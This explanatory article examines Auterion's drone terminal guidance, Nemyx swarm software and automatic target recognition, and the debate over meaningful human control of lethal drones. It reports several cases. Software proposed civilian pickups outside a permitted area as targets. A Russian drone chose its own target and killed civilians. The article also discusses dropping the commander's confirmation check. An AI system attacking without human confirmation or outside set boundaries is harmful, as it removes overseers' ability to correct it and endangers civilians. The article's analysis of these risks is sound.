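# Auterion and the debate over autonomous weapons and human control

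## How Auterion's drones follow and hit a target

Auterion makes flight software and small onboard computers for drones. It has its headquarters in Arlington, Virginia, and a European base in Munich. Lorenz Meier, a German scientist with a doctorate in computer vision, founded it with Kevin Sartori in 2017. Magill (2024), in *Auterion’s Skynode S Counters Russian Jamming*, credits Meier with creating PX4, flight control software that civilian and military drone makers use widely. The company's early business was civilian. Its technology helped carry out tens of thousands of drone deliveries for Walmart, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an August 2026 report by Katrina Manson. In May 2022 Auterion (2022) was advertising an onboard computer that could recognise, track and count objects, for uses such as public safety. Russia had by then begun its full-scale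 invasion of Ukraine, and Meier increasingly turned the company towards arming militaries.

Auterion's main military product lets a small attack drone fly the last part of a strike with no pilot steering it. The company presents this as a tool that completes the approach after a person chooses the target. Opponents of autonomous weapons fear that each generation of such products leaves the person less to decide. Many call for *meaningful human control*, under which people keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. Nobody has produced a definition that all sides accept, so this section first describes what the operator and the software each do during a strike.

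### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video sent by radio from an onboard camera, and an enemy can jam the radio link. Meier told Magill that in Ukraine jammers sit on "every trench, every tank, every vehicle", so the video cuts out just as the drone nears its target. Even without jamming, the link weakens near the ground, where trees, buildings and the curve of the Earth block radio waves. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video over the final stretch, where a small steering error makes the drone miss.

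*Terminal guidance* is automatic steering over that stretch. Auterion sells it on Skynode S, a combined computer and flight controller that costs in the mid-hundreds of dollars, according to The Decoder. The operator first sets a *target lock* by marking an object in the camera image, and the drone tracks that patch of pixels from frame to frame. All the computing happens on the drone. According to *MC Follow*, Auterion's instructions for the app that steers multicopters towards an object, the app's inputs are the line of sight to the object and the rate at which that line turns.

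If a drone is closing on an object and the direction to the object stays constant, the two are on a collision course, whether or not the object is moving. The drone needs no GPS position, map, or information about what the object is. A lock works the same way on a tank and on a tractor, so the person who taps the screen has to tell them apart.

### Seven tasks, three configurations

A strike consists of seven tasks: find a possible target, classify it, choose it, authorise the attack, approach the target, hit it, and call off the attack if something changes. The table shows who does each task in three configurations. The first is a single Skynode S drone. The second is a swarm under Nemyx, Auterion's software for coordinating several drones in one attack. The third is a newer version with *automatic target recognition*, software that detects and classifies possible targets in sensor images.

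| Task | One drone with target lock | Nemyx swarm | With automatic target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator, on the video | Operator, on the video | Software |
| Classify | Operator, with optional software labels | Operator | Software; a commander checks |
| Choose | Operator | Operator picks the targets; software allots them to drones | Software proposes; a commander checks |
| Authorise | Operator, once per drone | Operator, once for the group | Commander |
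| Approach | Software | Software, including spacing and timing | Software |
| Hit | Software | Software | Software |
| Call off | Operator, while the link works | Operator or commander, while the link works | Unclear |

### One drone

Auterion's *Strike UI*, the manual for the operator's screen, describes how to attack a target with a single drone. The operator presses Track and taps the target in the video. The picture zooms in, and the operator can shift the marked region with arrow controls. A Strike button then blinks yellow, and pressing it starts the attack.

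The operator can abort after the lock, and even after the attack has begun, by pressing Strike again, provided the command reaches the drone. A multicopter then keeps its heading for 2 kilometres, adjusts its height and hovers, while a fixed-wing drone ends by circling. Auterion does not state how late in the approach the operator can abort and still spare the target.

Jamming can leave an operator who has pressed Strike unable to call off the attack. In a data sheet for SLM-10, its guidance software and reference design for a 10-inch attack quadcopter, Auterion (2025) advertises that the drone continues its attack after losing the link. Armies buy terminal guidance for use in these conditions.

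The same software includes a more cautious option, the standard mode of MC Follow, in which the drone keeps the object in view but moves closer only while the operator pushes the stick forward. In a special mode that requires a licence, the drone continues after the operator releases the stick, once following has started. In either mode, the operator can end the approach by switching to another flight mode. Standard mode in effect requires the operator's continuous consent, but the stick signal travels by radio, so a strike through jamming presumably needs the licensed mode.

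The drone can lose its lock on an object even while the link is working. Smoke or a tree can hide the patch of pixels it is tracking, and a sharp turn can move the patch out of the frame. Auterion limits how far the drone tilts and turns to keep the object in the camera's view, but neither set of instructions gives a procedure for when the tracker loses the object. The drone might hover, continue on its last heading, or lock onto something that looks similar, and the danger to people nearby depends on which it does.

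### One operator, several drones

Manson's report describes a swarm attack on a farm in Maryland. An operator launched five small quadcopters, which lined up in a V. The target, a working British tank from the Cold War, stood at the far end of a cornfield. On a handheld display, the operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and selected five patches of pixels on the tank. The operator then flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. After that, the drones flew themselves, each towards its own patch, and they would have followed the tank if it had moved. They crossed 200 metres and hit its side one after another. They carried chalk instead of explosives, so the tank survived, though one drone caught fire.

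The time one operator has to reconsider the attack by all five drones depends on their speed. At 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, they cover the 200 metres in ten seconds. At 30 metres per second they take just under seven seconds, and at 10 they take twenty. The 20-metre figure is close to the average that Auterion's data sheet implies for the SLM-10 design, whose range of 25 kilometres and endurance of 20 minutes work out to about 21 metres per second, though the Maryland drones may have been a different model.

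Auterion advertises that SLM-10 can engage targets from over 1,000 metres. At the same assumed speed, a drone that locks on from that distance would fly for fifty seconds or more. The operator would have longer to call off the attack if the link holds, but more could also change around the target. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 70 metres in fifty seconds.

Soldiers had used the same method in Hawaii the previous November, during a large US Army exercise at Schofield Barracks. Kirkendall (2025), in *How Auterion’s Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC*, reports that Auterion's engineers put Skynode S and Nemyx into locally built Kestrel quadcopters in under 24 hours and had 20 flying within three days. Within two hours of training, five soldiers were flying coordinated strikes from a single device. In one simulated engagement, the operator found four light vehicles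 on the video and marked them with Pixel Lock, the swarm version of the target lock. The drones then flew to the vehicles and attacked with no further input. Kirkendall works for Auterion, and the attack was simulated, so the exercise is better evidence of how quickly soldiers can learn the controls than of how the drones would perform against an enemy. Rozouvan (2026), in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, reports Meier's statement that the software could handle far more than 20 drones.

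In a test with live explosives on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a National Guard base in Florida, one operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three separate targets with armour-piercing warheads. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and terminal guidance and kept the drones out of each other's way. The company calls the setting operationally realistic, but by Manson's account the targets were inflatable tanks, which cannot drive away or shoot back.

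Unlike a single drone, a swarm needs a way to decide which drone attacks which target. Biggs (2025) reports in *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions* that at a demonstration in Munich in December 2025 with ten drones from three manufacturers, people set the target and Nemyx handled the timing and allocation. iHLS, relaying an article in Interesting Engineering, describes a swarm engine that fits Auterion's account of the Florida test. If one drone fails, another takes over its target without any outside command. If communications fail completely, each drone continues towards its assigned objective. Commanders can also disarm the whole swarm at once, but the order has to arrive by radio, so it cannot reach a drone that has lost communications.

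Auterion's marketing describes a larger role for the software than it had in the Hawaii and Maryland demonstrations, where a person identified the targets and decided what to attack. At the launch of Nemyx in September 2025, Auterion (2025) quoted Meier as promising a system that "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats".

### When software finds the target

With automatic target recognition, software does the first two tasks, finding and classifying targets. Developers must train it on thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects on a battlefield and tell friend from enemy, according to *Strength in swarms*, the British Army's account of a military experiment with drone swarms.

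The single-drone manual describes an optional object detection app that suggests targets by drawing labelled boxes over the video. The operator can tap a box to lock onto that object, or ignore the suggestions and set an ordinary lock by tapping outside the boxes. The newer version has a graphics processor on the drone, and by Meier's account its software both finds and selects a target, which a human commander always checks before allowing the strike. The commander therefore approves or rejects a proposed target rather than choosing one from the whole scene, as the operator can with the earlier version.

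Manson writes that the technology can already run the whole sequence without a person. The commander's check is therefore a rule the user follows, and the drone could attack without it.

A person is said to be *in the loop* if they must approve each attack, and *on the loop* if they supervise and can intervene, but the terms are used loosely. Auterion is one of 27 companies the Pentagon selected for Swarm Forge, a competition to develop autonomous drone swarms. A defence official told Manson that people in the trials are on the loop. The official said the drones may detect and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice. If the drones have to wait for that confirmation, most people would call it in the loop. The label therefore leaves open the important question of whether the drones would attack if the commander did not respond.

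The check caught a mistake in a Swarm Forge trial in June 2026. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area. The commanders rejected the targets. The official, who did not name the companies involved, suspected that the software had fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota Hilux trucks in deserts. With a plain target lock, a person chooses the target, so the software could not have made this mistake.

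### How many are in use

Auterion's large deliveries to Ukraine began with a Pentagon contract for 33,000 "strike kits" that add its guidance to drones. DroneXL (2025) puts the contract's value at $50 million. By January 2026 the company had shipped over 30,000 of the kits. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, reports that Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering a larger order, of 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with Skynode S, in July 2026. He cites a defence source who said the German government is paying for it. The French-language site Developpez.com values the contract at $100 million, or about $2,000 a drone, in *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*.

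The only figures for combat use come from Meier, who by August 2026 counted 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine by drones with Auterion technology, hundreds of them with automatic target recognition. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces told Manson they could not comment. If Meier's count is right, fewer than one strike in six used target recognition. The number of strikes is at most a fifth of the number of kits Auterion had shipped by January. This ratio is not a hit rate, since some kits may still be in storage and others may have flown under manual control or gone down before reaching a target.

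Each of these drones attacked alone. As of August 2026, Auterion's swarms had struck only test targets, but the company has been preparing to supply them to Ukraine. Janes (2026) reported in April that Auterion plans to build thousands of longer-range drones with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix, and that they will be able to run Nemyx, Auterion's swarm software. Many of the older drones may not need replacing, because Auterion said when it launched Nemyx that every Skynode unit it was then shipping to Ukraine could receive the software as an upgrade.

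## Auterion's case: a person picks the target and software flies the final approach

When Auterion launched Skynode S in June 2024, Meier compared it to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. A soldier who fires a Javelin chooses the target, and the missile steers itself there. If it destroys the wrong vehicle, people blame the soldier or the officer who gave the order, not the missile. If the comparison is sound, they should likewise blame the operator who sets a target lock or the officer who orders the strike. Meier said Auterion was not trying to build fully autonomous killing machines, and The Decoder quotes him as adding, "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous."

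### How far the missile comparison goes

Armies call the Javelin a *fire-and-forget* weapon. The gunner frames the target in an infrared sight and fires. An infrared camera in the missile's nose then tracks the target and guides the missile to it while the gunner takes cover. The missile has no radio link to the gunner, so nobody can call it off after launch. An Auterion drone gives its operator more control because the operator can still call off the attack, at least while the link works.

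The comparison fits best when the operator of a single drone has a clear view of a tank and locks onto it. But a Javelin gunner sees the target before firing, whereas a drone operator usually launches first and then looks for a target on video sent by radio. Many attack drones in Ukraine still use cheap analogue video with poor resolution, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A cheap camera also makes tracking harder in a cluttered scene, such as a row of parked cars, where many patches of pixels look alike.

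Price and numbers matter too. Sawers (2026) notes in *Auterion to equip 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with precision guidance tech* that a Shrike costs far less than Western armies usually pay for a guided weapon. Soldiers tend to save expensive missiles for tanks and other valuable targets. They can afford to use a $2,000 drone on a van or a single person, and it is much harder to tell whether those are civilian. By July 2026, Meier put the total for the year at more than 100,000 systems, Biggs (2026) reports in *Auterion’s CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*.

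The comparison with a Javelin fails for the version with automatic target recognition, because that version's software picks out possible targets, whereas a Javelin attacks only what the gunner has selected.

### Jamming and moving targets

Terminal guidance works well against the jamming that drones most often meet near a target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. A drone that locks on from farther away can cross that zone without its pilot's control. It can also fly through jamming from its own side, which Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, described as a frequent problem.

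A pilot also struggles to hit a moving target. The same study puts the signal delay between drone and pilot at two to three seconds, during which a truck driving at 36 kilometres an hour covers 20 to 30 metres. Software on the drone avoids this delay because it uses the camera feed directly.

This protection begins only once the software locks onto the target. The operator needs working video to find and mark the target, and a long-range jammer can cut the video before that. In a 2024 interview quoted by The Defense Post (2024), Meier said terminal guidance "can't be jammed", which is a reasonable description of the last stretch of the flight. In its launch announcement, Auterion (2024) claimed "immunity to jamming" without limiting the claim to that stretch. Auterion (2024) also published a version of the announcement that limits the claim to the terminal approach.

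### What the hit rates measure

Meier said in 2024 that drones with Auterion's guidance had hit their targets 100 percent of the time in their first deployments in Ukraine. He put the hit rate for manually flown drones that lost their link to jamming at 20 to 40 percent. He expected the 100 percent rate to fall but stay above the rate for manual drones. In the launch announcement, Auterion claimed an increase "from 20% to over 90%". The version with the narrower jamming claim has no percentages.

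Neither Meier's figures nor the company's come with a sample size. Auterion mentions "hundreds of test flights" and successful engagements at the front, but does not tie the percentages to either. A small sample can produce a perfect score by chance. A drone with a true hit rate of 74 percent would hit every target in about one of every twenty ten-flight trials. The percentages also depend on which flights Auterion counted. If it counted only drones that had achieved a lock, it left out all those that crashed or were lost to enemy fire on the way. Finally, Meier chose a weak baseline for his comparison, since manual drones perform worst when jammed.

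CSIS's figures are less dramatic and probably more useful. Its interviews, covering the war up to about the end of 2024, suggest that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Ukrainian units could then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30–50 percent of the time, so they had less to gain. Some of the people interviewed make or sell guidance systems, and a drone counted as successful if it struck within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

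Later figures come mostly from other companies. Ryan Tseng, the president of the US firm Shield AI, puts the rate at 75 percent or higher in real conflicts for munitions that use its software, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. Germany's top military officer reported a hit probability above 90 percent in tests of the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, according to Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*. But Ukrainian soldiers who had tried the HX-2 at the front told the newspaper Die Welt that many crashed soon after take-off and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputes this, according to DW.

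Terminal guidance very likely makes an average pilot several times more effective under jamming, but nobody outside the company can tell from these figures how well Auterion's version performs.

### Hitting the wrong target accurately

A hit rate measures how often drones hit what their operators marked. If an operator mistakes a tractor for a military vehicle and the drone destroys it, the strike still counts as a hit.

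Suppose operators choose a legitimate target in 95 of every 100 attacks. With manual drones that hit 20 percent of the time, those 100 attacks produce 19 hits on legitimate targets and one on a wrong target. With guided drones that hit 80 percent of the time, they produce 76 and four. One hit in twenty is wrong in both cases, because better steering doesn't improve the operator's choice of target. An army that wants to destroy a fixed number of targets can launch a quarter as many guided drones and hit no more wrong targets than before, but if it launches the same number, it will hit four times as many.

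Accuracy does protect bystanders in another way. A drone that misses still comes down somewhere with its explosives, and guidance reduces misses. That is a good argument for terminal guidance when the operator has identified the target correctly.

### Too few pilots, and a larger enemy

Meier's manpower argument applies more to Western armies than to Ukraine's. Ukraine has many trained FPV pilots, and he doubts that the United States, Britain or Germany could train as many quickly. "You can't have 10,000 FPV pilots," he told Biggs (2026) in *Auterion conducts live fire swarm drone strike test*. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

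A typical strike with one FPV drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensors and the jamming, an engineer prepares the explosives, and a commander decides whether to attack. Swarm software can replace most of the pilots, but it does not prepare the explosives, and the commander is the person critics most want to keep.

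Saving manpower is a matter of survival for Ukraine because Russia has far more soldiers. The Ukrainian military's main aim for its technology is to take people out of direct combat. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* explains that Russia's Rubicon unit specifically hunts Ukrainian drone operators, so drones that need less piloting could save lives by letting crews work from farther back. Meier made a broader claim in Auterion's announcement of the Florida test: "This is how smaller forces defeat larger ones." The test, in which three drones hit three inflatable tanks, cannot establish that. A larger army can also buy cheap guidance, and Russia already has some.

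Russian forces began using machine vision on the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War. That was before Auterion launched Skynode S. If Ukraine gave up terminal guidance, it would lack a capability that Russia has, and this part of Auterion's case is hard to rebut.

The evidence that Russia has gone further is less clear. CSIS names Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, but adds that no country has fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. The same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if the second uses "fully autonomous" more loosely. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* also describes full autonomy as "well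 out of reach". Manson's view that the technology can already run a whole attack without a person is compatible with this, since software can be able to choose a target but choose badly.

These military arguments also support letting software choose the target. If jamming cuts the video before the operator can set a lock, only a drone that finds its own target can still attack. If pilots are scarce, an army will want each one to handle more drones. After the Florida test, Meier described the aim as striking "faster than the enemy can react", and waiting for a commander to check a target takes time. Anyone who accepts these arguments for terminal guidance therefore needs another reason to have a person choose the target. The obvious one is that choosing a target, unlike steering towards it, takes judgement about who and what is in the picture.

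### What Auterion has called autonomous

In 2024, Auterion advertised "fully autonomous flight to reach and destroy ground targets". Read strictly, "autonomous" describes only the flight, which fits Meier's statement that a person picks the target. But a buyer could easily think the software also picks the target. In September 2025, Auterion introduced Nemyx as a way to "strike multiple targets autonomously".

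The company gave people a larger role in its account of the Munich demonstration three months later. Auterion (2025) described the swarm as "guided by human operators", and Meier said, "Software has to do the heavy lifting, while humans make the decisions."

Auterion's recent products still have a person pick the target. In July 2026 Meier described an interceptor drone that a soldier points at an identified threat and launches. He called this the "crawl" stage of a "crawl, walk, run" plan. Launchers and closer links to air defence systems would follow. In October the company presented Nemyx VLS, a launcher that can stand unattended in the field for months with its drones charged and ready. Any vehicle with Auterion's technology can send it target data and trigger a launch. A person assigns every target and software automates what follows, according to CPM Defence Network's *Auterion Nemyx*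 (2026).

The wording has therefore gone back and forth, with no steady trend. The change in what the software does is clearer. In 2024 Meier thought much more was possible "without allowing drones to autonomously pick targets". By August 2026 he was describing software that finds and picks a target, which a commander then checks. Whether this crosses the line he drew in 2024 depends on how much the commander decides during that check.

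### Leaving the choice to governments

Meier now wants Auterion to be able to supply drones that attack without the commander's check if a customer asks for them, according to InternetUA's translation of Manson's report. He considers whether to use them a political decision, and he does not want to take part in the debate or bear responsibility for the outcome.

The case for this is serious because voters can remove a government, and courts and parliaments can investigate it, while a chief executive answers mainly to investors. A company that withheld a weapon from a democracy under attack would be making a decision about the war that nobody elected it to make. CSIS similarly argues that the US military should own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions", but would leave development to private firms.

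Auterion makes some political decisions of its own. Its *Code of ethics* commits the company to work only with elected governments in countries with a free press, and to avoid technologies whose purposes conflict with widely accepted principles of international law. Auterion also promises not to withhold its technology from democratic institutions. These commitments are consistent with each other, because Auterion judges which governments to trust and then lets them decide how to use its products. But the international law limit applies to democracies too, so the company cannot leave every question about use to its customers.

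Other suppliers have restricted how even a democratic government may use their products. Euromaidan Press notes that the US company Anthropic came into conflict with the Pentagon because it refused to remove restrictions on the use of its AI for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse and that refusing may hurt it, but does not settle whether a company should have that power.

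A more practical objection is that governments choose among the products that companies build. Auterion already shapes how soldiers use its drones by requiring a licence for the less cautious mode of MC Follow. It could likewise build drones that cannot attack a target proposed by software until a commander confirms it. Those drones could not attack such targets when jamming blocks the confirmation, and that is when some customers would want to skip the check.

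Because of software updates, the supplier's choices still matter after the sale. Auterion (2026) promises that the 50,000 Shrikes, too, will be able to gain swarming through new software. Germany, which is reportedly paying for them, could debate buying drones with terminal guidance and later end up with drones that can also swarm. Swarming by itself does not remove the person who picks the targets, but a government that wants to make the political decision Meier assigns to it would have to review the updates as well as the original purchase, and would need Auterion to explain what each update changes.

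## The critics' case: people are left with less and less to decide

Little of the criticism of autonomous weapons mentions Auterion by name. An exception is Manson's report, which, in InternetUA's translation, counts the company among a growing group whose technology could turn unmanned craft into all-seeing, swarming killing machines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots object to a whole class of weapons. Whether their objections apply to Auterion depends on what its drones do now and what they may do after the next few updates.

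The worry that fits Auterion best is *autonomy creep*, in which software gradually takes over targeting tasks from people without any single decision to field a fully autonomous weapon. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting completely.

Critics describe a series of steps that begins with jamming, which gives armies a reason to let software fly a drone's final approach. Drones that steer themselves can attack in swarms, so armies need fewer operators. One person cannot search the video from many drones quickly enough, so software starts to propose targets. The person then only approves or rejects them, and a software change can remove that task too. Each change has a good military reason, and nobody ever has to defend the whole sequence.

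### How far it has gone

Drones that fly themselves to a target are already common. Auterion has shipped tens of thousands of kits that do this, and Russia has similar guidance. The operator still chooses the target at this step.

Auterion has also shown that one person can command several drones, though only against test targets. Since the three-drone strike in Florida, it has flown two swarms of 11 drones at the same time, InternetUA reports. Other companies' swarms are already used in combat. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes Ukrainian squads using software from the US start-up Swarmer. The drones determine among themselves which one attacks first and when. Shield AI has planned a demonstration in which one operator will direct a swarm of LUCAS long-range attack drones, according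 to TWZ's *U.S. Military's LUCAS Kamikaze Drone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*.

A swarm's operator can still choose its targets. In Maryland, one person marked all five aim points by hand. The pressure to give up that choice comes from larger numbers of targets. If marking each target takes six seconds, five take half a minute and fifty take five minutes, by which time the first may have driven off.

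Software that proposes targets has also reached combat, if Meier's count of hundreds of such strikes is right. It can make targeting much faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps the US military identify targets. With it, 20 people in an Army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did in the Iraq war. In the US-Israeli war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An army that has worked at this speed is unlikely to go back to finding every target by eye.

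There is no public evidence that Auterion or a customer has removed the commander's check, but doing so would probably be easy. *Auterion Announces New Drone Swarm Strike AI* (McNabb, 2025) describes adding swarming as "just a software upgrade", and removing a confirmation step could presumably be one too. Meier wants to be able to supply drones without the check, but a customer would have to ask for them, which weakens the claim that full autonomy can arrive without anyone deciding on it. The critics' best answer is that changing software during a war attracts far less scrutiny than buying a new weapon.

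### A Russian drone without a pilot

Russia appears to have already removed the person from the final choice of target. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) relays the findings that Ukrainian officers and investigators gave The New York Times. Russian operators sent the drone towards a petrol station. Near the station, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded beside people sheltering there.

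The investigators found no radio antenna in wreckage from this and similar attacks, so nobody could have checked the target or called off the strike. They could also read the targeting code because the Russians had not encrypted the onboard computer. This evidence is strong, but it comes from one side in the war. In August the UN still referred to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones in battle, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapons controls*.

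Russia tested self-targeting for several months on the V2U drone, with a person still picking the objective in some flights. In May it began testing the capability on the Molniya, a drone it builds in large numbers. This quick expansion supports the critics' prediction about what armies do under pressure, but Auterion had no part in it.

The case is a weaker example of a machine choosing whom to kill. People decided to attack a petrol station, and the three victims died because the drone could not steer round a building. A pilot who had lost the video might have hit the building too.

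### An approval that means little

A commander can keep the power to refuse a target and still decide very little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and it is hardest to resist when people have no time to look properly. Suppose 20 drones each propose one target a minute to the same commander, who then has three seconds for each. On blurred video from a cheap camera, that may not be enough to tell whether a truck is carrying a rocket launcher or a ladder, so it becomes easiest to approve whatever the software suggests.

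In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts looked for a loss of control in weapons that armies already had. Loitering munitions are drones that wait over an area before attacking. Bode and Watts used public sources to catalogue the automated functions of 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired. They also studied how armies used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

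Manufacturers advertise most of these weapons as keeping a person in the loop. The operator authorises each strike on a target the system has designated, watches by video link and can abort. Bode and Watts conclude that automation nevertheless appears to have reduced operators' control and their understanding of the situation. As the weapons fly farther and wait longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. Human control may then be "more nominal than meaningful". Bode and Watts also raise concerns about the use of these weapons against people and in populated areas.

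Public sources may list a munition's range and sensors, but they seldom record how long an operator looked at the picture or how often operators refused a target. Bode and Watts acknowledge that these gaps severely limit what anyone can conclude about the quality of control. They found references to AI for only two of the 24 weapons, and they published about a year before Auterion launched Skynode S. Their findings are a reason to ask how Auterion's customers use the check, but they don't show how those customers use it.

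### What happens when people check a machine

Few experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice have involved the military. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target identification task. Each cadet made an identification, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

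This is encouraging for anyone who relies on a commander's check, but the test was much easier than making decisions in combat. The cadets were volunteers filling in a survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. They also formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas Auterion's target recognition software proposes a target first, and the commander has to judge it with that suggestion already in mind. An experiment that showed the advice first and allowed a few seconds for each answer would be much more informative.

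More accurate software does not necessarily fix the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose software proposes 200 targets, ten of them wrong, and a wary commander catches eight, so two wrong strikes go ahead. A better version proposes only four wrong targets, but the commander has come to trust it and catches two, so there are still two wrong strikes.

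People also sometimes reject a machine's output when it is correct. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

Kahn and colleagues also question a well-known example of hasty approval. Early reports suggested that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on each target that a system called Lavender generated in Gaza. The researchers think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept. If so, giving operators more time for each target would not have solved the problem, because commanders had set the standard.

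### The white pickups

The Pentagon's Swarm Forge trials come closer to real conditions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that companies had to fly at least four drones at once and that the Pentagon wanted to see "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions, including finding and destroying targets. The Pentagon asked for both "minimal operator intervention" and "meaningful human command", which are hard to combine.

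The Pentagon also wanted to be able to adjust, during a mission, how confident the software must be before it classifies an object. Lowering that threshold produces more proposals, including more false ones, so the commander could find them harder to check in the middle of a battle without anyone installing new software.

In the June 2026 round, some drones proposed attacking civilian white pickups outside the permitted area, and the commanders refused. A defence official suspected that earlier training on similar trucks had caused the proposals.

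Jamison (2026) reports in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that the Pentagon picked 25 companies for the round. Lockheed Martin was among those that demonstrated swarm software. The official told Manson that Auterion had performed well but did not name the companies whose drones proposed the pickups, and nothing ties the error to Auterion.

Auterion's defenders can fairly say that the check worked. Critics see the same event as evidence that the check must stay, because without it the drones could have attacked civilian vehicles.

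The mistake was also fairly easy to catch, because a commander could have rejected the pickups for their location alone. A civilian truck parked among military ones inside the area would have been harder to identify. Manson does not say how many targets the drones proposed or whether commanders approved any wrong ones, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

If the official is right about the cause, the mistake could also be repeated more widely than a tired pilot's misjudgment of one truck. Faulty training affects every copy of the software, so a hundred drones could misjudge the same kind of truck on the same day.

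The Pentagon wants companies to correct such errors as quickly as possible. It planned a third round for September, in which Auterion, Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and others would attempt the harder task of launching several drones from one launcher. No results appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the software has improved.

### Letting a drone choose inside a boundary

In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported in September on a Swedish test in which a person drew a map of where the drone could attack and the software chose the target within that area.

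How much control this leaves depends on the place. Someone who draws a line around an empty stretch of the front can be fairly confident that everything inside is military. They can be much less confident about a village, and people may enter the area later. Bode and Watts want to limit the area and duration of such attacks and prohibit autonomous use in populated areas.

The software also has to keep to the boundary, and some of the Swarm Forge drones did not, because they proposed pickups outside it as targets. A programmer can make the software reject every target outside the boundary, but the drone then has to determine its own position, which is difficult when an enemy jams GPS. A boundary also protects civilians only if the person who sets it wants to protect them. The Molniya's operators, for example, chose a petrol station as the place it would attack.

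### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

UN Secretary-General António Guterres thinks only humans must make life-and-death decisions. Hale (2026) reports in *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* that he called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a global ban. The best reply is that people choose badly too, and that more people would die under a ban if software chose better.

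*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fight, snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all indicated the enemy's position, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The position was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but still wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat.

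Guterres objects to a machine having the power to choose targets at all, whether or not people choose well. Anyone who agrees must be willing to leave the decision to people even if more die as a result. Those who would let software choose need evidence that it makes fewer mistakes, and the white pickups are evidence of the opposite. The objection does not apply to a plain target lock, since a person has chosen the target.

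The Red Cross is also concerned that responsibility for errors would become harder to establish. In a joint appeal in August 2026, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and Guterres raised this concern and warned of "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The appeal does not call for a blanket ban, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

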